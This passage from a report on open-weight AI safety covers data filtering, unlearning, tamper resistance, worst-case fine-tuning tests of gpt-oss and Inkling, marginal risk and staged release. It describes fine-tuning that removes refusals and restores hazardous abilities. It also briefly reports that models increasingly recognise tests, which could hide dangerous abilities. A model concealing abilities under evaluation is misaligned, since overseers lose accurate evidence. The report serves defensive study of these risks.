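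Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

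Hacking may be the hardest case because the knowledge needed to attack a computer system overlaps with what programmers and defenders need. Casper and colleagues list separating the two as an open question. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's research into whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence, and Anthropic warns that some may be impossible to separate cleanly. This is a serious gap because the clearest recent evidence of danger from open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, concerns hacking, while the best evidence for filtering concerns biology and medicine.

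### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss with much less effect. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Within a larger study of what attackers could turn gpt-oss into, they also compared it with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests. The researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology because OpenAI had not cut its biology data, but it did no better relative to its general ability.

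This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*. A scientific fact usually appears in many documents, so training on half of them still exposes a model to most of the facts. Some of OpenAI's biology tests also required models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, which takes general reasoning as well as knowledge. And o4-mini was an imperfect comparison, since it may have differed from gpt-oss in other ways that affected its biology scores.

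Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result may be partly good news, because attackers might not gain much by training gpt-oss on extra biology. But if so, that is probably because the model already contains the biology knowledge that the filter was supposed to limit.

A trial at Anthropic had a clearer effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33% relative to a baseline of random guessing, and the model kept its useful abilities. The three results suggest that a filter's details matter a great deal. Outsiders can rarely compare those details, because model cards seldom include the amount of data removed or the computation used to remove it.

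### Whether filtering works in larger models

The main follow-up studies of 2026 used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, so they can't show whether its results hold at the scale of today's leading models. For comparison, gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

The smaller studies show how filtering changes as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as a neighbouring subject to preserve. Their best method hid individual medical words and phrases instead of discarding whole documents.

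With this token filtering, their largest model used about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For filtering whole documents, the figure was only about 30 times. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the measure compares each filtered model with an unfiltered one, which also improves with size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar trend in models with up to 5 billion weights, though the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subject than the smaller filtered ones.

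The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights. Already at small scale, when they deliberately mislabelled some of the text, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some of its other knowledge.

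### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after a model has acquired it. One widely tested method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the numbers that a model calculates internally as it reads. In simplified form, it adjusts the weights to minimise:

‖h(x) − r‖² + α·‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

In this formula, x is hazardous text, y is ordinary text, and h is the model's internal calculation at a chosen layer. The first term pushes the calculation for hazardous text towards r, a fixed list of random numbers, so that later layers receive no useful information. The second term keeps the calculation for ordinary text close to h₀, its value before unlearning. The number α sets the weight given to preserving the model's other abilities.

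Circuit breaking, a related method, also preserves the model's calculation for ordinary text, but for hazardous text it pushes the calculation in a direction unrelated to its original one.

Tamper-resistant training has a more ambitious aim, which is to make a safeguard survive later changes to the weights. One family of methods rehearses the attack. The developer copies the model partway through training, tampers with the copy, measures how much harmful ability has returned, and adjusts the original so that the same tampering would achieve less. The general objective is to choose weights θ that minimise:

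U(θ) + λ·E[D(a(θ))]

U is the model's error on useful tasks, a(θ) is the model after a simulated attack a, and D is the attacked model's harmful ability. E is the average over the simulated attacks, and λ sets how much weight the developer gives to resistance relative to usefulness.

Each rehearsal includes a small training run, so the method takes a lot of compute. It also prepares the model only for attacks similar to those rehearsed, and Casper and colleagues observe that researchers have so far rehearsed a narrow range. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, the best-known method of this kind, out of their comparison because it was compute-intensive and delicate. Earlier tests had also found that models trained with it resisted further training poorly and were less fluent.

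### How long the safeguards last

Researchers measure durability by training a protected model on the hazardous subject and recording how much training it needs to match an otherwise identical unprotected model. A fair test uses the training settings that restore the ability fastest, since a real attacker would look for them too.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used this approach to test a method that suppresses knowledge during pretraining. They filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table gives the results for their largest model, which has about a billion weights.

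| Safeguard | Medical text needed to catch up with the unfiltered twin | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

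Suppression did far better than the alternatives, and its advantage grew with model size. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

Filtering looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where models resisted 300 million tokens of further training. The two studies used different subjects, models and measures. Glarou and Jaggi measured how long a model took to predict the text of medical papers as well as its twin, while O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance*, asked models questions about specialised facts. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns many rare facts, which would explain part of the difference. Until researchers agree on a common test, a claim that one safeguard lasts ten or twenty times longer than another means little without details of how each was tested.

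Results also depend on who does the testing. Casper and colleagues found that designers often report that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, even the best last only a few hundred training steps. The more resistant defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Unlearning probably mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it. Roland and colleagues tested an unlearning method called MaxEnt and found that the model recovered nearly all of its lost ability after further training on the hazardous subject. Models that had never seen the material gained much less.

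Unlearning can still add to the protection that filtering provides. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking made models worse at using hazardous text supplied with the question, which filtering alone could not do. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no combination worked when the testers both trained the model further and supplied the text.

### Safeguards lost by accident

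People who customise a model for harmless purposes can weaken its safeguards without knowing it. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models did not gain knowledge of the hazardous biology. Tse and colleagues describe earlier research in which training on common, harmless datasets also made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

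Suppose a clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model on thousands of messages about appointments, and the model helps in every example. Training changes some of the weights that produced refusals, and nothing in the clinic's data restores them. The clinic then checks that the model books appointments correctly, but has no reason to ask it about weapons or self-harm, so it doesn't notice that the model has become less likely to refuse.

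A developer can reduce this problem by releasing more than the weights, for example a guard model such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which screens requests and answers. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the guard, so the clinic keeps that protection.

Good documentation helps too. If the developer publishes its safety tests and the original scores, the clinic can repeat the tests after fine-tuning and see what has changed. The documentation should also explain which safeguards are in the weights and which depend on other software, because customers won't check whether a safeguard still works if they don't know it exists.

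Developers also need to test how filtering affects refusals. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions but answer everything else. The model with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, but wasn't noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, which would make it useless to most customers.

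### Choosing a filter before the costliest training run

Deadlines affect data filtering more than they affect most other safety work, because a developer has to choose the filter before pretraining, usually the most expensive part of building a model. If the developer later finds that the filter missed something, such as hazardous papers in another language, they can't easily remove that knowledge from the model. Casper and colleagues point out that such a mistake may show up only at the end of a long training run, and that fixing it could require retraining the model from scratch.

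Retraining gpt-oss-120b would take up to 2.1 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need almost nine days, and the developer would then have to redo its safety tests. A company that releases a new model every two or three months would find this delay hard to accept, even if it could afford the computing. It would be tempted to try unlearning instead, which is quicker but easier to reverse, or to leave the problem for its next model.

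Developers can also plan from the start to postpone some of the data filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before training Beam, but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training. The report doesn't cite a deadline as the reason, but the improved filter can benefit only a later model.

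Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression still worked when they began it 60% of the way through pretraining, so developers can put off the decision to use it. In a model with 521 million weights, starting late gave slightly more resistance than starting at the beginning, but did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. All of these models had learned from filtered data throughout, so the results don't show that late suppression can make up for a missing filter.

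A model's behaviour is easier to change late in training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, changes to the last 10% of base training produced most of the benefit. A developer can therefore revise that part without retraining the model from the start.

Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, also lets developers wait until after training to choose which hazardous knowledge a model keeps. It adds a small module to the model for each hazardous subject. When the training text is about virology, training mostly changes the virology module and often leaves the general weights alone. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of that knowledge. In a test on a model with 800 million weights and four hazardous subjects, one training run produced five versions of the model that would otherwise have needed five separate runs. When half of the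 training data had no labels, GRAM removed hazardous knowledge better than filtering did.

This could make filtering more attractive commercially, because a developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved customers. But Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in its Claude models. The tests also measured how well models predict text, not how well they do real tasks.

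A simpler option is to train the filtered model first and teach the hosted version the missing material afterwards. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that this would take fairly little effort for the developer but a lot for an attacker. The developer would still need a working filter before the main training run began.

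## Testing what others could turn the model into

After filtering a model's training data and teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, a developer still has to find out how much of that work other people could undo. Most safety tests don't measure this, because they examine the model as the developer ships it. Wallace and colleagues observe that developers of recent open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the shipped model refuses unsafe requests.

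OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how misleading a model's score as shipped can be. One test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20%, and gpt-oss as shipped scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and that copy outscored the experts.

The research group FAR.AI calls the difference between a released model and the same model without its safeguards a "safety gap". Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that this gap is growing, so tests of the released model probably reveal less than they used to. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which Bengio and colleagues warn could hide dangerous abilities. Further training helps with this too, because it can separate abilities a model lacks from those it only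 suppresses, according to Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*.

In worst-case testing, the developer decides how much money, skill and time to assume an attacker has, makes the model as capable of harm as that attacker could, and compares the result with a baseline, such as the best model already available. Few developers do this. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models specially trained for a dangerous task, and that there was little evidence of how well it had followed through.

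### Choosing the attacker

Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker. Ordinary users don't change the weights but use published tricks to get past refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's.

Even a developer that worries only about ordinary users has to test for stronger attackers, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

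Developers are often vague about the attackers they imagine. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) examines the safety policies of twelve developers. The AI company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions, although attackers can modify their models freely.

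Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels. The last column of this table uses them to describe the attacker that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | Attacker in the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Writes prompts | Extends what the field thinks possible | Can retrain a finished model but not build one from scratch |
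| Knowledge of the subject | None | Mastery | Enough to collect specialist data |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people | Not stated |
| Equipment | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Strong training infrastructure |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | At least $1 million for computing |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | Not stated |

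The missing time limit matters because an attacker with more time can make more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone using a private computer to search public code for flaws might manage that many, but someone attacking a live system would risk discovery long before then. A tester who doesn't know which attacker to assume can't tell whether to allow five attempts or several hundred.

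### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker could bring the larger gpt-oss model to "High" capability in biology or hacking. Under OpenAI's internal safety framework, a model with High capability in biology gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI tracks a third area of severe risk, AI self-improvement, but the researchers left it out because the model was far from dangerous there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

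The assumed attacker was an expert with a large budget, but this threshold concerns novices. The combination makes sense if the expert passes the altered model on to novices.

The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. Next, they trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking. They compared both with OpenAI's o3, a leading hosted model that the company had judged to be below High. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

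| Biology test | Level set by human experts | gpt-oss after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating a threat | About 20% | Above |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Mistakes in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below |
| Mistakes in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below |

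The altered model knew a lot about biology but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. In the research paper, it scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how, a difference that is probably noise, and lower on the other three tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the final version of the model, puts o3 first on know-how as well.

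SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Further training helped less with hacking. The altered model stayed three points behind o3 on the professional challenges, and neither could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which training on hacking didn't fix. Other ways of drawing out more ability added at most four points.

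OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that neither version reached High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and wrote that their results "contributed to" the decision to publish the weights.

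They may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because they used fairly small training sets and simple software tools, and didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. That makes it less certain that gpt-oss was below High. But they probably overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added beyond that of other open-weight models, because they didn't give any of those models the same extra training.

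### What outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. It gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour session with its researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones.

The review led OpenAI to improve the study by adding training data on faulty lab procedures and a troubleshooting test whose answers aren't online. Both changes strengthened the evidence on troubleshooting, the ability that mattered most. As METR (2025) explains, o3 had already passed the expert level on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A model's score on that test could therefore decide whether OpenAI rated it High.

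METR still wanted to know what scores would lead OpenAI to rate a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can confirm that gpt-oss fell short of experts on two tests, but they can't check whether that was enough to rule out High. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed a reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

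Transformer, an AI news site, criticises OpenAI in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* for relying on a shifting standard and its own framework, without external oversight. The complaint about oversight is only partly fair, because outsiders did improve the methods, though none of them could stop the release. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. Transformer also points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

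### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines' own tests covered three areas. The first was the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their ability to apply it. The second was harmful requests in general, including some made to a model that could use tools. For the third, the company paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. It reports that both models did about as well as other open-weight models in all three areas.

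Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for cases where the model broke the company's rules for it. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.

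Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that testers used versions with refusals suppressed. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk". The remaining weakness was that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play or made indirectly.

This assessment covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's worst-case study, which didn't cover vulnerable users or loss of control. But the model card gives much less detail about worst cases. It includes scores for the model as released, such as 78% on the adversarial part of the FORTRESS safety benchmark, compared with 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96% for the hosted model Claude Fable 5. It gives no scores for the altered versions, which an attacker would use.

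Thinking Machines recognised that a model can add risk without being more capable than its rivals, so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of running and customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. At full precision, Inkling needs about 2 terabytes of graphics memory, or sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), a compressed Inkling-Small runs on a single newer chip and scores 40% on a general index, compared with Inkling's 41%. Far more people could therefore afford to run the smaller model. The company still concluded that Inkling-Small added no material risk.

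### Marginal risk as a difference between two worlds

Both companies based their decisions partly on marginal risk, which is the difference between two possible worlds:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

Without the release, people would still have hosted models, earlier open-weight models, search engines and textbooks. If a dangerous instruction is just as easy to find without the new model, the model adds no risk by repeating it. A release can also reduce risk, for example if the model helps defenders more than attackers. By January 2025, experts broadly agreed that people should judge the risks of openness by comparing the risk with and without the release, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

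Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a framework. Basdevant and colleagues list its six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the release would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
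6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to work out the marginal risk of open models. Researchers disagreed partly because they had studied different steps in assessing that risk and made different assumptions.

OpenAI's gpt-oss study is fairly thorough on the threat, the comparison with other models and the uncertainties, but it hardly examines defences. Suppose the altered model helps a novice plan a biological attack that requires ordering DNA from a supplier. The release adds less risk than the test scores suggest if suppliers screen orders well, but may add more if they don't. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk.

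A trial with volunteers can measure the difference more directly, because one group uses AI models and the other does not. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices answered questions about biosecurity. Those with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only ordinary internet search. This is a large effect on knowledge, but building a working weapon takes much more than correct answers. The trial also measured how much all those models together add to internet search, while a developer deciding whether to publish another model needs to know how much it adds to the models already available.

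Comparing results between developers is even harder. If one company assumes the attacker is a student with $1,000 and another assumes a professional team, their results may differ even for the same model. Zhang's profiles would at least show that the assumptions differ, and companies could use them without agreeing on which attacker is most likely.

### How small additions accumulate

The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss fell within a few weeks, while OpenAI was still studying it, only because other companies released their own models. OpenAI had at first mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss on biology.

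If every developer compares its model with the latest ones, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer may release a model if it raises risk by no more than 5% over the current level, and ten releases in a row each raise it by 3%. Every release passes, but the increases compound to a total of 1.03¹⁰ − 1, or about 34%. If there were 1,000 serious attacks a year before the first release, there would be about 1,344 after the tenth.

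| Release | Rise over the previous level | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 3.0% |
| Second | 3% | 6.1% |
| Sixth | 3% | 19.4% |
| Seventh | 3% | 23.0% |
| Tenth | 3% | 34.4% |

Testers might not notice the individual steps. Some scores in OpenAI's study were uncertain by several percentage points, so a small real increase could look like no increase. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to High or beyond without any clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

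*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes two further criticisms. The first is that a developer whose planned model would add too much risk can reach the same level through several smaller releases, each of which passes. The second is that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. That calculation assumes that each company's model adds to the risk from the others. Ten nearly identical models would add much less, because an attacker needs only one.

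A fixed baseline would reveal the accumulation. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and the paper recommends that developers state their choice. In the example above, a 5% limit measured from the start would block the second release, and a 20% limit would block the seventh.

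But a fixed baseline can block a release that does no harm. After the tenth release, a model that matched the best available would add nothing, yet comparing it with the original level would show a 34% rise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that static standards could handicap developers whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, while moving baselines could allow "risk creep".

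GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how one company lowering its safeguards could prompt many others to do the same. Total risk might then rise even if each company thought it was only matching its rivals. For example, a model that gives bad medical advice probably does more harm as more people use it, whether or not other models give the same advice.

A sensible compromise is to use both baselines. Comparing a model with the latest ones shows what its release would change, and comparing it with a fixed starting point shows how far all the releases have raised the risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether growing abilities call for a different release threshold, and repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, tools or form of release changes materially. The review should also count improvements in defences, since these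 can lower the total risk. If the total risk has risen too far, one company's review can't settle which of the ten developers should have stopped.

### What testers need, and what a deadline removes

Testers who want to estimate the worst case need the weights. Tse and colleagues call for audits with full access to the weights and the model's internal calculations, because a tester who can only send requests to the model can't try most of the changes an attacker could make.

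These tests also need money and specialists. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. It also recruited scientists with doctorates to set the human baselines for two of its biology tests, 19 for one and 12 for the other. However, Tse and colleagues suggest simpler tests for models well below the frontier and the most intensive ones for open-weight models that surpass the best hosted models.

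The clearest evidence about time pressure comes from METR's review. OpenAI asked reviewers only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. It adopted five of METR's seven recommendations for drawing out the model's abilities more fully, and two of its six for additional evaluations. A developer short of time may therefore improve its existing tests before adding new ones.

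This is only one case, and a shortage of time doesn't explain every refusal. OpenAI's published reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations were mostly that the changes would add little or would remove a useful test. It also said that broader changes to its criteria were outside the scope of the release. But the 14-day rule excluded slower tests before anyone could recommend them, so the count doesn't include everything the deadline removed. Those tests probably included a trial with volunteers, since recruiting people and watching them work takes time.

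Comparisons with other models were also incomplete. SecureBio finished its analysis before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, so OpenAI had to compare gpt-oss with them itself. OpenAI lacked the capacity to give every rival the same harmful training as gpt-oss. These omissions are less serious than skipping the attack on the developer's own model, but they make that model's marginal risk harder to judge.

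Even 14 business days is twice the seven that Moonshot planned between Kimi K3's hosted launch and the release of its weights.

Developers can save time by starting this testing before the model is finished. OpenAI tried its methods on o4-mini first and gave reviewers those results, so they could criticise the design early. It then tested a nearly final version of gpt-oss while it still had time to change its plans. The developer still has to check that the final version behaves similarly, but that takes less time than starting the whole study after training ends.

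## Releasing in stages, and the test case of GLM-5.3

Worst-case tests estimate what an attacker could do with a model, but they can't show how many people will try or how well their targets will cope. Developers can learn some of this through staged release, widening access step by step while they can still stop.

### From model sizes to kinds of access

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2. It announced the model in February but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence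 of misuse.

By then the delay had lost much of its effect, because two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and published their own copy of the full model in August 2019. A developer that holds back its weights gains time only until someone else releases an equivalent model.

OpenAI also learned less from the GPT-2 stages than it might have, because each stage involved a different model, and a small model being harmless is poor evidence that a large one will be. Solaiman, who had worked on that release at OpenAI, later arranged release options by how much access they give outsiders. Recent proposals take the same approach and move one finished model through several kinds of access.

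### What each step can reveal

Thinking Machines suggests vetting defenders, offering monitored access through an API and hosting fine-tuning before publishing weights. Each step produces different evidence, and so can give a developer different reasons not to go further.

| Step | What the developer can learn | What should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | What the model can do when skilled people push it | A dangerous ability that defenders can't yet counter |
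| Monitored hosted access | What customers and attackers actually ask for | Serious misuse that only the provider's filters and bans hold back |
| Hosted customisation | Which further training weakens refusals or adds harmful abilities | Cheap or harmless-looking training that makes the model dangerous |
| Published weights | How people change the model, if they share the result | Nothing can reverse this step, but the evidence can delay the next model |

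A model can look safer on a hosted service than it would be with its weights released, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the provider's filters. If those filters block 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse, a developer that counts only the successful one would expect little harm from release, so the total number of attempts is a better measure.

Hosted fine-tuning is closer to an open release. Tse and colleagues point out that customers can override a model's safeguards this way even when the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can then inspect the training examples to see which ones weakened the safeguards, but it won't learn what people could do by editing the weights directly.

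Small trials can also mislead. If vetted testers try 300 times to make a model carry out an attack and never succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. (With no successes, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of independent tries.) At that rate, someone with a private copy who made 10,000 tries would succeed about 100 times.

Tse and colleagues mention another step, controlled downloads, in which only approved users receive the weights. This gives researchers nearly everything they need, but a single leak makes the weights public. Meta gave the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies were circulating publicly about a week later.

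Thinking Machines acknowledges that wider access helps defenders learn but also gives more people the chance to misuse the model. It wants developers to move through the stages quickly, because lessons about an old model are less useful once attackers have a newer one.

### A fixed period to prepare

Another proposal is for developers to warn the people a release could harm and give them a fixed period to prepare before the weights come out. If the model is good at hacking, those warned would include banks, hospitals and the maintainers of widely used software. If it knows a lot about biology, they would include companies that sell DNA. Computer security has a similar custom called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and often allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details.

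A developer that has publicly promised a 90-day wait would find it awkward to shorten it because a rival has launched something. The people affected could also plan around the date. But the date doesn't depend on whether they are ready, and the right length varies with the harm. Programmers can often fix a flaw in days, though users may take months to install the fix. DNA suppliers might need longer to improve their screening. A person targeted with fake sexual images can't prepare at all.

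Ninety days is also a long time in this market. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 eight weeks after GLM-5, so if it had given 90 days' notice for each, it would have announced the newer model before it could publish the older one's weights. Few developers would accept such a delay unless their rivals did too.

Defenders already get some warning from the lag that AISI measured between hosted and open-weight models. A fixed period would add to that warning and matter most to defenders without access to the hosted models.

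### Three rules for deciding when to open

A staged release needs a rule for when to move to the next stage. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiers of openness based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. They would let developers share capable models under the right conditions, but restrict or withhold them where there is a credible threat of misuse. The tiers would apply only to advanced models. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, so treating them all alike would make little sense.

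Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, who should publish weights only if there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Users can remove most safeguards from open weights, so someone who reads this standard strictly might block any model with a seriously dangerous ability. A more lenient reader might accept a promise that defenders will adapt.

Thinking Machines asks whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready. A model that is too risky today could therefore become acceptable next year, with no change to its weights, if defenders improve. At each step, Thinking Machines would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". This rule requires evidence before access widens, but it treats openness as the goal, so a developer would need a reason to keep holding a model back. Thinking Machines attaches no numbers to the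 rule.

Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework, from November 2026, goes into much more detail. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment is where and how people will run the model, including whether anyone oversees it.
- Threat source is who or what could cause harm, from a criminal team to an honest user's mistake.
- Enabling capability is what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights after modifying them, not what the model does as shipped.
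- Societal resilience is how well society can withstand the harm and recover, for example by patching software quickly.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues set the threshold lower for open weights than for a hosted model with the same abilities, because more people can modify open weights and nobody can supervise them all. They leave loss of control over AI out of the framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

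The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that attackers have modified | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as hacking or biological weapons | Suspend or postpone release |

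The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. Tse and colleagues recognise that most of the measures that make a yellow model tolerable, such as checking who its users are, stop working once its weights are public. On a strict reading, a yellow model would have to become green before its developer published the weights without restrictions. It could become green if its safeguards became much harder to remove or society became better defended.

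Tse and colleagues leave the thresholds to "a holistic judgment" across the four dimensions. They take their red lines from a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but they give no scale for any dimension and no formula for combining them. Two careful teams could therefore agree on every test result and still put the same model in different zones. Resilience is especially hard to judge, because a developer knows far more about its own model than about how quickly the world's hospitals install updates.

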